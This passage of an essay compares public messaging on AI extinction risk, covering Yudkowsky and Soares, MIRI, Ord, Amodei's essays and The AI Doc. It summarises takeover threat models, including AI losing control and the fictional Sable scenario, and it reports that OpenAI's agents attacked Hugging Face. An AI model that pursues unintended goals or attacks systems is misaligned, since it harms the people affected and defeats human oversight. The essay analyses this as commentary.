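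The obvious response is to give up, and Yudkowsky tried to prevent it by defining dignity so that people could go on earning it. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and

dignity gained, in bits = log₂(odds afterwards / odds before)

Raising humanity's chance from one in a million to two in a million doubles the odds, which is a gain of one bit. Raising it from 50 to 51 per cent gains only about 0.06 bits, although it adds 10,000 times as much to the probability of survival. Measuring progress in bits changes how the work feels to someone who believes the chance is close to zero, but it doesn't change which of two projects is better, because anything that raises the probability also raises the odds.

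*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that this might be useful because people who think nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, even when one option is clearly better than the others. In fear-appeal terms, Yudkowsky described an extreme threat with almost no response efficacy, then offered readers a different goal they could reach.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* calls the framing "demotivating and depressing". In card games, a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win them the game. One commenter under the original post said that, emotionally, it amounted to giving up. Another said the thought that their family would die soon made them more motivated, and they were considering leaving a well-paid job to work on the problem. Comments are poor evidence about readers in general, but these suggest that the same gloomy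 text can discourage one person and mobilise another.

In the post, Yudkowsky also attacks the argument Wiblin put to Ord, that people who doubt lasting safety is possible should act as if it were, because their work would matter most in that case. Yudkowsky thinks people never stop at one convenient assumption. They assume away the next unpleasant fact too, and end up planning for a world that hardly resembles the real one. This is a fair warning about how people might use Wiblin's argument, though it doesn't refute his arithmetic.

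The date caused some confusion. Yudkowsky and Soares later endorsed an explanation that only the title and a closing exchange about April Fool's Day were jokes. MIRI had adopted no such strategy, but the pessimism was sincere. In the *Transcript* of a follow-up to Yudkowsky's interview on the podcast Bankless, the host quotes a MIRI executive saying, "We've given up hope, but not the fight."

### One sentence, hundreds of signatures

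In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and investors, along with the heads of the major AI companies, signed a 22-word statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be made a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) quotes it in full.

The sentence doesn't quite meet the definition of a doom-centred message. It gives no probability, so someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent could sign it as readily as Yudkowsky. It also leaves out how AI might kill everyone and what anyone should do about it. The vagueness probably helped the organisers collect the signatures that made the sentence news.

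In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord describes the statement as part of a rapid political change. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, issued a similar warning. Then 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at a British summit on AI safety, and Britain and the United States set up safety institutes. Ord calls this an "amazing shift" over 16 months in what people regard as politically acceptable.

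The order of events is well documented, but the statement's influence isn't. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during the same 16 months, and Ord also counts American restrictions on chip exports to China, which came before the statement. Politicians may have reacted to the technology, to the signatories or to each other.

An open letter in March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In a reply in *Time*, which MIRI (2024) recommends, Yudkowsky argued that a pause wasn't enough and that "We Need to Shut it All Down". He wanted governments to agree on a worldwide halt and to be willing, if necessary, to destroy a rogue data centre by military force.

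### If anyone builds it

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) took this case to the general public in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, which reached the *New York Times* bestseller list within weeks.

**The book's claim** is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. Superintelligence here means AI substantially better than humans at every mental task. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) calls losing control the "default outcome". Engineers train a modern AI as a network with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers or more, rather than writing its goals line by line, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. The AI wouldn't have to hate people to kill them. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if such machines don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend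 to die as a side effect".

The book's imagery comes partly from evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Training may likewise produce an AI with goals its makers never intended. The middle of the book is a short story in which a company called Galvanic leaves an AI named Sable to think overnight for sixteen hours. The story gives readers a disaster to picture, much as Ord does with the submarine off Cuba, although that crisis was real and ended safely.

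The book's tone is calmer than Yudkowsky's earlier writing. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* credits Soares with about half the work of making his co-author's "polarizing style" readable. Lawfare, a law and national security website, finds the prose persuasive but the thesis unproven. It says the book can't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last question is important for a campaign because an incident like the attack on Hugging Face could frighten governments into acting while they still can, and doom would then no longer be the default.

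The book proposes an international ban on large-scale AI training, with monitoring of the specialised chips and, as a last resort, military enforcement. It devotes far more space to the problem than to the proposal. Researchers have since drafted an agreement of this kind, with legal prohibitions and several methods of verification. They think it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but admit that the political will does not yet exist.

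Yudkowsky and Soares offer hope in their last chapter, "Where There's Life, There's Hope". Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, agrees with them that psychological pressures are driving AI developers recklessly forward, but is less optimistic that people can delay superintelligence everywhere until alignment is guaranteed. Ord's sympathetic reviewers had similar doubts about his remedies.

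Still, the title contains a remedy, which the title *The Precipice* does not. Nobody will die of the technology if everyone refrains from building it, and people can refrain without first inventing a vaccine or working out how to align a superintelligence. This remedy is simple to explain, but it works only if every country and company follows it.

### Ord and the doom message compared

| | Ord | Yudkowsky and Soares |
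|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | One in ten for AI this century; about one in five if people build something more intelligent than humanity | Close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods |
| Who has agency | Humanity, often treated as a single agent | Mainly the governments of major powers, since one builder anywhere is enough |
| What they ask of the reader | Take existential risk seriously and, if able, give time or money | Take the danger seriously and support a worldwide halt |
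| Picture of the future | A very long and splendid one, if people are careful | Extinction, unless people wait until they know how to build such AI safely |
| Time available | At most a few centuries for the whole Precipice; for AI, nobody knows | "Years or decades" |

Ord's "one in ten" looks further from Yudkowsky and Soares's "everyone dies" than it is, because his figure includes the chance that nobody builds such a machine, while their claim assumes that someone does. Ord puts the chance that people build it this century at 50 per cent, and the chance of then losing control at 20 per cent. Replacing the 20 with 95, to stand in for Yudkowsky and Soares, raises the total to about 48 per cent. They still differ widely on the chance of losing control once the machine is built, which Ord puts at 20 per cent and they put at nearly 100. On either view, the danger disappears if nobody builds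 it.

The difference in agency also affects what restraint can achieve. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that if the most careful companies stopped, a less careful one would destroy the world a year or so later. A scientist who resigns or a company that slows down therefore achieves little alone. This makes MIRI's demand very large, but MIRI asks little of individuals. In its 2024 communications strategy, it says the best way to help is to talk about the risk with friends and family. It also asks people to share its material and to vote with the danger in mind. Most readers can do these things, so self-efficacy is less of a problem than the word "shutdown" suggests, but they have little way of knowing whether their conversations bring a treaty any closer.

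MIRI shares more of Ord's picture of the future than its public message implies. A footnote to the strategy says that never building smarter-than-human AI would be "tragic" and would waste a great deal of humanity's potential, the subject with which Ord opens his book. MIRI wants humanity to build such AI eventually, once people know how to do so safely, but a reader who sees only the slogan could easily conclude that MIRI wants people to give up the technology for ever.

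Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world. In July 2026 he gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the speed of scientific progress. His 80 per cent range ran from about three years away to more than a hundred.

How urgent a proposal sounds depends on when the reader expects superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for a bleak forecast in 2025, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group says people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 would see this as a twelve-year delay, while Ord would expect something like it around 2040 anyway.

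### How Ord came to support a moratorium

When an interviewer suggested to Ord in 2020 that slowing technology was untenable, he agreed and said he didn't recommend trying. He thought arguing against technological progress would be a poor use of energy for the few people who cared about the long-term future, and would probably just "annoy and alienate" the people they hoped to convince.

By 2024 Ord was more worried about the speed of AI development. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he says that competition between Microsoft and Google might push AI laboratories into riskier releases and make it harder for them to "pull the emergency brake". He was more encouraged that the newest systems had learned from vast amounts of human writing, so the difficulty had shifted from giving them enough information about ethics to making them care about it. He welcomed regulation but did not call for a general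 slowdown. He called the overall picture mixed and said none of his estimates had moved far.

He discussed the lessons of past scientific moratoria with Forethought in 2025, and by July 2026 he was openly arguing for a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers that word to "pause" because a pause suggests that work will resume automatically, whereas a moratorium lasts until society finds a compelling reason to lift it. He hasn't decided where to draw the line, which could be a limit on what systems can do, how fast they improve each year, or how much computing power companies use to automate AI research.

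Ord offers a fairly ordinary moral argument for a moratorium on superintelligence. Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War, and most of the world has never seriously considered whether it wants superintelligence. He also thinks America and China could check each other's compliance, as the two superpowers did during the Cold War when they sawed bombers in half and left the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. He accepts that a moratorium could backfire, for instance if many companies waited just below the limit with growing stocks of chips, ready to race when it ended.

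Ord has changed his position, but he hasn't completely reversed it. In 2020 he was talking about technological progress in general, and he now wants to stop one technology. His old reason for caution has also weakened, because a campaigner who argues for slower AI no longer has to start alone. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (Hunt), a British peer describes a coalition of leading AI scientists, Nobel laureates, faith leaders and others who demanded a prohibition in late 2025.

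Ord's demand is now close to MIRI's, although he doesn't claim that extinction is the default. So a campaigner can ask for a halt without saying that everyone will otherwise die. She only has to persuade people that the risk is too high to impose on the public without its consent.

### Why MIRI won't soften the message

Early in 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. In a recap of that year, MIRI's communications team described the aim as persuading policymakers and the public to shut down frontier AI development worldwide before it is too late.

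The communications strategy, written by MIRI's communications manager, reports that several people had advised the institute to be more diplomatic, stay close to what politicians already find acceptable, and not risk its credibility by sounding weird. MIRI considered the advice and rejected it. In its view, many other organisations already take the pragmatic approach, and some of their staff agree with MIRI in private but say something weaker in public. It also thinks audiences are tired of political manoeuvring and can tell when someone is manipulating them.

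MIRI uses this message mainly because it is asking for so much. It believes politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, "including their children". Legislators compromise, so a moderate warning might win only a moderate law, which might save nobody if MIRI is right about the danger. For the same reason, MIRI wants to "shatter" the range of acceptable policies rather than shift it.

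The strongest argument in this case is about honesty. If Soares believes that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, he would mislead people by telling them only that it deserves careful oversight. This is true even if the softer message is more popular. The same argument wouldn't justify Ord using MIRI's words, because he doesn't believe them.

MIRI's claim about persuasion is much less certain. Nobody has shown that only the full message can motivate drastic action, and MIRI says it is hard to measure how well its interviews and articles work. Roniger's experiment offers some evidence for the claim, since her fearful article increased support for a six-month pause the most. But readers found that article less credible, and a pause is a far smaller request than a worldwide shutdown. MIRI accepts that people may ignore it or stop inviting it in the short term, and hopes that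 its reputation for plain speaking will outweigh this later.

MIRI also makes the less dramatic request that governments and laboratories install an "off-switch", meaning the monitoring of computing power, the agreements and the procedures they would need to halt dangerous AI development quickly. A politician who thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong could still vote for that as a precaution.

### Many people say they are afraid

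The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. In polling that accompanied the statement, 64 per cent agreed and only 5 per cent favoured carrying on as at present. In the polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, majorities worried about losing control of AI, and in the survey by Coleman and colleagues, majorities called preventing extinction a top priority.

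These figures suggest that campaigners can now talk about extinction without seeming fringe, but they don't show that most people are deeply worried about it. Losing control of AI need not mean extinction, and campaigners published the 64 per cent figure to support their own statement. People also readily agree that a danger matters when the question mentions nothing else, and extinction did much worse when Coleman and colleagues asked people to rank it against other issues.

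There is little evidence that people act on the fear. Lennard reports mass opposition to data centres and campaigns to keep AI out of classrooms, but she presents these as responses to harms that people can already see. Many people have bought a bestseller about extinction, but buying a book takes little commitment. A 2022 poll found that nearly 40 per cent of Americans believed they were "living in the end times", but most of them presumably continued to plan for the future.

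A better test would record how likely people think extinction from AI is, then check a year later which of them had written to a representative, donated or changed how they voted. Researchers would also have to account for politically active people, who may hear the warning sooner. Without such a study, the polls mainly show that politicians could restrain AI without much public resistance, not that voters will punish them for doing nothing.

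### Warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026, people building AI began to sound more like its critics. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had agreed on safety standards. A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Lennard writes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had joined the calls for a slowdown by 14 September.

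These warnings differed. Coxon said that AI *could* kill everyone, while Yudkowsky and Soares say that superintelligence built with present methods *would*. Pachocki named a problem and a remedy, the two parts of a standard fear appeal. Coxon also gave up his job, which goes beyond ticking a box in a poll.

On 29 September Donald Trump met AI executives at the White House. The Associated Press reported that six companies had signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it falls far short of the prohibition campaigners wanted. The warnings may have helped bring it about, but so may the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' wish to avoid stricter rules.

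### "Both alarmist and advertising"

Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. He argues that companies worth so much money have to persuade investors that they own the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. Such a machine, he suggests, could surely also handle routine work such as email.

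OpenAI and Anthropic did have a commercial interest, since both were considering stock market flotations at enormous valuations when their leaders issued the warnings. Serazio also points out that the industry had survived an earlier round of alarm in 2023 and attracted hundreds of billions of dollars since. But he doesn't show that the warnings brought in any of that money. Investors could have been responding to sales or to what the products could do.

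Some evidence counts against the idea that AI companies profit from warnings of extinction. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, though stocks fall for many reasons. Serazio himself studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. If extinction sold subscriptions, one might expect the commercials to hint at it. But a company might reassure its customers while impressing its investors with its power, so a good test would look at investors separately.

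Serazio says the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not the speakers intend it. That is fair as a point about effects, but the charge is hard to answer because evidence of sincerity doesn't count against it. The best reply is to look at what the speaker asks for. An executive who warns of extinction and then releases the next model on schedule invites suspicion. MIRI wants to shut down frontier development altogether, which is hard to explain as advertising. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon had left before his equity vested.

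### Diverting attention

Lennard, writing in the Intercept, says talk of existential risk is "highly convenient" for the executives whether or not they believe what they say, because it draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. She finds the timing suspicious, since the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in schools.

The timing is documented, but Lennard inferred the diversion. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi count against diversion among ordinary readers, but not in legislatures, which are closer to her concern. Campaigners can partly address that concern by supporting measures that deal with both kinds of harm, such as making companies liable for the damage their systems cause.

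### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the suspect had earlier told podcast journalists that AI would probably end the human race. He also had a manifesto that predicted humanity's destruction and listed AI leaders to kill. Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader had come to see AI as a threat to humanity and to embrace violence to stop it.

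Abrams argues that apocalyptic talk may be making such violence worse. Someone who thinks the end is near may accept greater risks and feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She cites the Islamic State and white supremacists who try to hasten society's collapse, and says both have used apocalyptic ideas to justify killing.

If Abrams's account is right, the suspect in the April attack held the belief that doom-centred messages spread. That makes a connection plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular message led to the attack. A violent person may go looking for a cause, and a great many people have heard that AI could kill everyone and have not attacked anybody. There are also too few cases to tell whether a calmer public debate would have prevented an attack. But campaigners shouldn't dismiss the objection on those grounds, because a message that reaches millions of people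 could do serious harm even if it affects almost none of them in this way.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of this in 2022, when he wrote that no extreme and unethical act would save the world and that people shouldn't abandon their ethics for a plan that is going to fail. He also conceded that some of his self-proclaimed fans might not be safe to be around, and said he had failed to teach them what he knew. His argument is weaker than a flat prohibition because it may not restrain someone convinced their own plan would work. The book's logic implies a more specific reason not to attack individuals. If anyone who builds superintelligence will kill everyone, hurting one executive leaves all the other builders at work and makes the international agreement harder to reach.

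Softening predictions of doom may not be enough, because moral condemnation can also single people out. Ord now hopes researchers will come to see the most reckless AI work as deeply wrong, and he has suggested that the creator of one dangerous technique might be among the worst people who ever lived. He wants to change what scientists are willing to do, as happened with human cloning, and he isn't calling for anyone to be punished. But an unstable listener might take in the condemnation more than the rest of the argument.

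Abrams agrees that AI leaders must be open about the risks. She wants them to rely on "facts and not fear". This is sensible advice against exaggeration, but it helps little when the speaker believes the facts are frightening. A campaigner who believes this can still explicitly reject violence, direct her anger at rules and institutions instead of named people, and give her audience something lawful to do.

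## Hopeful messages about AI after The Precipice

Ord was looking for a way to talk about hope five years before *The Precipice*. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) defined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of possible futures, weighted by probability. They defined its opposite, an existential eucatastrophe, as an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before, and existential hope as the chance of such an event. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

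"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" uses as its main example a totalitarian regime that takes over the world, leaving only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is one in fifty. If freedom had been certain before, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 2, so it is an existential catastrophe. If people later escape, expected value rises back to 100, which makes the escape a eucatastrophe. The origin of life was probably also a eucatastrophe.

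Hope in this sense is compatible with deep pessimism. If humanity has a five in six chance of getting through this century and would be safe afterwards, getting through raises expected value by only a fifth, but if the chance is one in twenty, it multiplies expected value by twenty. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could therefore talk about eucatastrophes as sincerely as Ord does.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought some people were already trying to avert particular threats, while others were trying to prepare the world for whatever comes. The second aim resembles what Ord later called existential security. A forum post announcing the report, also called *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, gives MIRI as its example of an organisation that reduces risk and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as its example of one that increases hope. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*,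 the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks how useful the idea of a eucatastrophe is likely to be in practice. The idea is hard to use in public because hardly anyone will understand the term "existential eucatastrophe". Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves recommend saying "extinction risk" where possible because everyone understands it.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, took the name Existential Hope for a programme about positive futures. The Future of Life Institute ran a worldbuilding contest in which entrants described a plausible and attractive world in 2045 with advanced AI. Entrants in a contest like this have to work out how people might reach a good future, and the worlds they describe can be easier to picture than a billion habitable years. But it would take an experiment to find out whether reading about such a world changes anyone's mind.

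### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published a much longer hopeful message, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. It describes what the world might look like if powerful AI arrives and "everything goes right".

He usually talks about risks because he thinks markets will deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, whereas people can still change how likely the dangers are. He also thinks a company that praises AI can seem to be spreading propaganda or trying to distract people from the downsides. He dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets, and he thinks talk of uploaded minds and space exploration puts most people off. But he also thinks fear isn't enough to motivate people, and that they need something to fight for that will make them set their quarrels aside.

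He defines powerful AI as software that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doesn't expect it to solve everything at once, because cells take time to grow, clinical trials take years, and some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict.

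Amodei is hopeful about medicine because he thinks a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that more talent would produce them faster. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. People might then defeat most diseases within five to ten years of powerful AI's arrival.

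He is less confident about other subjects. He calls his ideas for improving democracy vague and possibly "unrealistically utopian", and he suspects that nobody has yet done a good job of imagining an economy in which AI does everything.

Like Ord, Amodei tries not to alarm people with a strange future. He writes mostly about disease, mental health and poverty, and says in a footnote that "tame is good" because people can absorb only so much change. But he is more definite than Ord about politics. He hopes for a revival of liberal democracy and admits that not everyone will agree with the values in his vision, while Ord leaves such choices to the long reflection. Amodei warns against seeing technology in religious terms, but ends by calling his vision "a thing of transcendent beauty".

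### Growing up quickly

In January 2026 Amodei published a companion essay about the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Like Ord, he takes his central image from Carl Sagan. In the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". Amodei thinks humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power and may not be mature enough to use it. The good world of his first essay is the adulthood that follows. Near the end, he imagines the same test taking place on thousands of planets, an image that resembles the passage from Sagan that opens Ord's first chapter.

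Amodei shares Ord's worry that power is growing faster than wisdom. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. But he describes the technology as much harder to avoid than Ord does. He calls the passage through adolescence "inevitable", and says powerful AI probably became inevitable with the invention of the transistor, or even with fire. The FrameWorks Institute advised against giving this impression, though Amodei also says the outcome depends on people's choices.

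Amodei also offers more detailed remedies than Ord's reviewers found in *The Precipice*. They include limits on chip sales to authoritarian countries, laws requiring companies to be open about risks, and higher taxes on the winners if AI makes a few people enormously rich. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommends the essay more for these remedies than for its warnings.

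| Text | Order of danger and promise | What comes after the danger |
|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice*, 2020 | A long future, then the danger, then a plan | Existential security, the long reflection, then the fulfilment of humanity's potential |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | The promise, on condition that people deal with the danger | Cures, growth and freedom within five to ten years of powerful AI |
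| *The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026 | The danger, with the promise as the destination | The world of the 2024 essay |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | The benefits, then the danger, then a slowdown | The same benefits, somewhat later |

Unlike Ord, Amodei goes almost straight from the danger to the splendid future. If most cures arrive within a decade of powerful AI, people will be living in that future before they have had much time to discuss whether they want it.

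### The call to slow down

In his January essay, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September he wanted companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his position because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He adds that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

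He had allowed for this in January, when he wrote that stronger evidence of danger might justify much stronger action. But his main objection to slowing down had been that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI, and evidence of danger doesn't remove that problem. To address it, he proposes putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating among democracies, and seeking whatever agreement is possible with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

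Amodei says society needs time for public deliberation, which brings the slowdown a little closer to Ord's long reflection. But he thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make AI safer, while Ord had centuries in mind for the reflection.

By November, Amodei was calling the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", which is close to Ord's image of the ledge. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause. He also objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. This is a fair criticism of comparisons such as Ord's Russian roulette, and it conveys that action can work. Most readers don't train AI models, but as voters they could at least ask candidates about the principles Amodei proposes for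 legislation, which include compulsory testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

### An apocaloptimist at the cinema

Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for the documentary *Navalny*, started making *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* when he was about to become a father and worried about the world his child would inherit. The title's last word combines "apocalypse" and "optimism", as De Facto Film Reviews' *The AI Doc* explains. According to Bui's *Could AI Make This Documentary?*, Roher and his co-director, Charlie Tyrell, expected to need a year but took three, as investment grew and the technology kept advancing.

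The filmmakers interviewed more than 30 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Screen Anarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) reports that Elon Musk agreed to take part but never turned up. In *Movie Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes how the film's mood changes as Roher panics about AI, panics more when he hears about extinction, looks for reasons to be optimistic, gets "somewhat fooled", and then listens to people who worry about more everyday harms. Some of the optimists tell him there has never been a better time to be born.

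The film opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026 and took $646,020 in its first weekend. The Numbers' *The AI Doc* gives total takings of $1,271,825, which would be about 106,000 tickets at $12 each. Streaming may have reached many more people. In September, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now conveniently watch it. That figure measures access rather than viewing, and it comes from an organisation whose co-founders appear in the film.

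Reviewers disagreed about whether the balance worked. Screen Anarchy's critic called the film a must-see and thought its position between the two camps reflected real uncertainty, though it might sound "frustratingly noncommittal". Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* found the film more anxious than technically rigorous, with little that was new. According to LiFO's *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες και βάζει τους ισχυρότερους ανθρώπους*, a Greek article on the film's reception, the New York Times critic found it often interesting but ultimately more confusing than clarifying, while Variety's critic thought it frightening but necessary.

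They also disagreed about its mood. Bui found the film bleak and expected sceptics to leave with much the same views they had brought. In Upworthy's *'The AI Doc' documentary on Netflix is horrifying, hopeful, and beautifully human*, a viewer who had been "blissfully burying" her head in the sand about AI until she came across the film describes being riveted and finding it both terrifying and incredibly hopeful. Fear-appeal researchers would recognise her earlier avoidance, but one viewer's account can't establish that the film's mix of fear and hope overcame it.

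The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* offers viewers of the film a discussion guide, seven principles for AI and a movement to join, which it presents as the way for ordinary people to "get a seat at the table". These suggestions raise self-efficacy a little, since anyone can download a guide, but they are much less specific than the Yale students' plan for getting a tetanus injection.

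Roher still sounds afraid. In an October interview, Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he said he was "really scared" and struggling to put what he had learned out of his mind. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology argued in the same interview that the race between companies and countries will change once they fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to a rival. Harris expects shared fear to produce the cooperation that Amodei expects from shared hope. Both are guesses about how executives and governments will behave, so we can't learn much about who is right from experiments on the public.

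### When the speaker sells the technology

Amodei's worry about sounding like a propagandist was reasonable. If AI cures diseases, Anthropic will probably make a great deal of money, so his most hopeful claims are also good for business. People have also suspected a profit motive behind executives' warnings of extinction. Quartz described his January warning as coming "from a podium built out of venture capital".

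Some readers trust Amodei even though he runs a company that sells AI. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha doesn't believe the accusation that he stirs up fear to protect his company's position. She sees him as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming. e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*, on a legal technology blog, finds him more believable than Sam Altman because Amodei trained as a scientist and has a reputation for gloom. Altman also runs a company that sells AI and often makes similar predictions, but the writer regards him as a salesman.

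A speaker's position can also both help and hurt him. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks Amodei's January essay is for people who know the basics and will listen because of who wrote it. They listen because Amodei sees the newest systems from the inside. He has that view because he builds and sells them, which also gives readers a reason to suspect a financial motive. Ord doesn't have that inside knowledge, but he promised to give away his earnings from *The Precipice*, so readers have less reason to suspect him of wanting their money.

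One way to judge a speaker with a stake in the outcome is to look at what he would give up under his own proposal. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did the same. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that the company had already submitted a confidential draft of the documents for a stock market flotation. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* notes that some people read the September essay as a marketing ploy before the flotation, while others thought it didn't go nearly far enough.

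Amodei also says that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. That is a sensible way to win over rivals, but it makes the proposal weaker evidence of sincerity than one that required Anthropic to give up its lead. He replied in November that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders will find it easier to check what the evaluators report than his motives.

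A speaker with a financial interest in AI can still be right. In his 2024 essay, Amodei suggested that a group of experts in biology, economics and international relations should write a better version of it. Experts with no shares in AI companies could make much the same promises and raise less suspicion. Researchers could test how much the author's identity matters by giving readers the same hopeful article and randomly naming a company head, a hospital doctor or a university philosopher as its author. They could then ask readers how much they believed it and whether they wanted stricter rules for AI.

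### Complacency and impatience

Hope can also make people relax, as the experiment on good news about carbon emissions suggested. Amodei writes that many of AI's benefits seem inevitable unless the risks derail them. Someone who remembers only that the benefits seem inevitable might just wait for the cures. Amodei would reply that this is why he spends more time on the risks, since those are what people can change.

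Amodei's kind of hope may be more likely than Ord's to make people impatient. Ord describes a future that could last a billion years, so a two-year delay would take up one part in 500 million of it. Amodei promises cures within years, and a patient with a serious disease may not have two years to wait. He knows this from his own life, and begins his September essay by recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

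A reader with a sick parent could easily finish that paragraph wanting AI to go faster, but Amodei then asks for it to slow down. He answers that progress "will still seem fast" and that the technology could cause catastrophic damage if safety work doesn't keep up. This is a good argument for society as a whole, but someone who expects to die during the delay will find it harder to accept. Hopeful people in Roniger's experiment also tended to be less keen on a pause. A campaigner for a slowdown might do better to describe the distant future, as Ord does, than the imminent cures Amodei describes.

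### Promising more than anyone knows

Amodei says repeatedly that he is guessing. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". In 2024 he had counted the five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, and his whole vision had depended on everything going right. He may now think powerful AI is very close, but someone who first reads the prediction in the 2026 essay won't see either condition.

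He is vaguer about the chance of avoiding disaster. In January he called humanity's odds "good" without giving a number, and ended by saying that in the darkest circumstances people somehow find the strength and wisdom they need, seemingly at the last minute. In a LessWrong discussion, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, one contributor compares this strategy to Inspector Clouseau and Buffy the Vampire Slayer. The joke is fair, because only a species that has survived can look back on its narrow escapes.

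Amodei argues that a concrete vision does more for discussion than a heavily hedged one, even if most of its details turn out to be wrong. His reasons for optimism include the thousands of researchers working on how to steer AI and the first laws to regulate it. His medical predictions also have a practical advantage over Ord's vision of the far future, because people will be able to check them within a decade or so.
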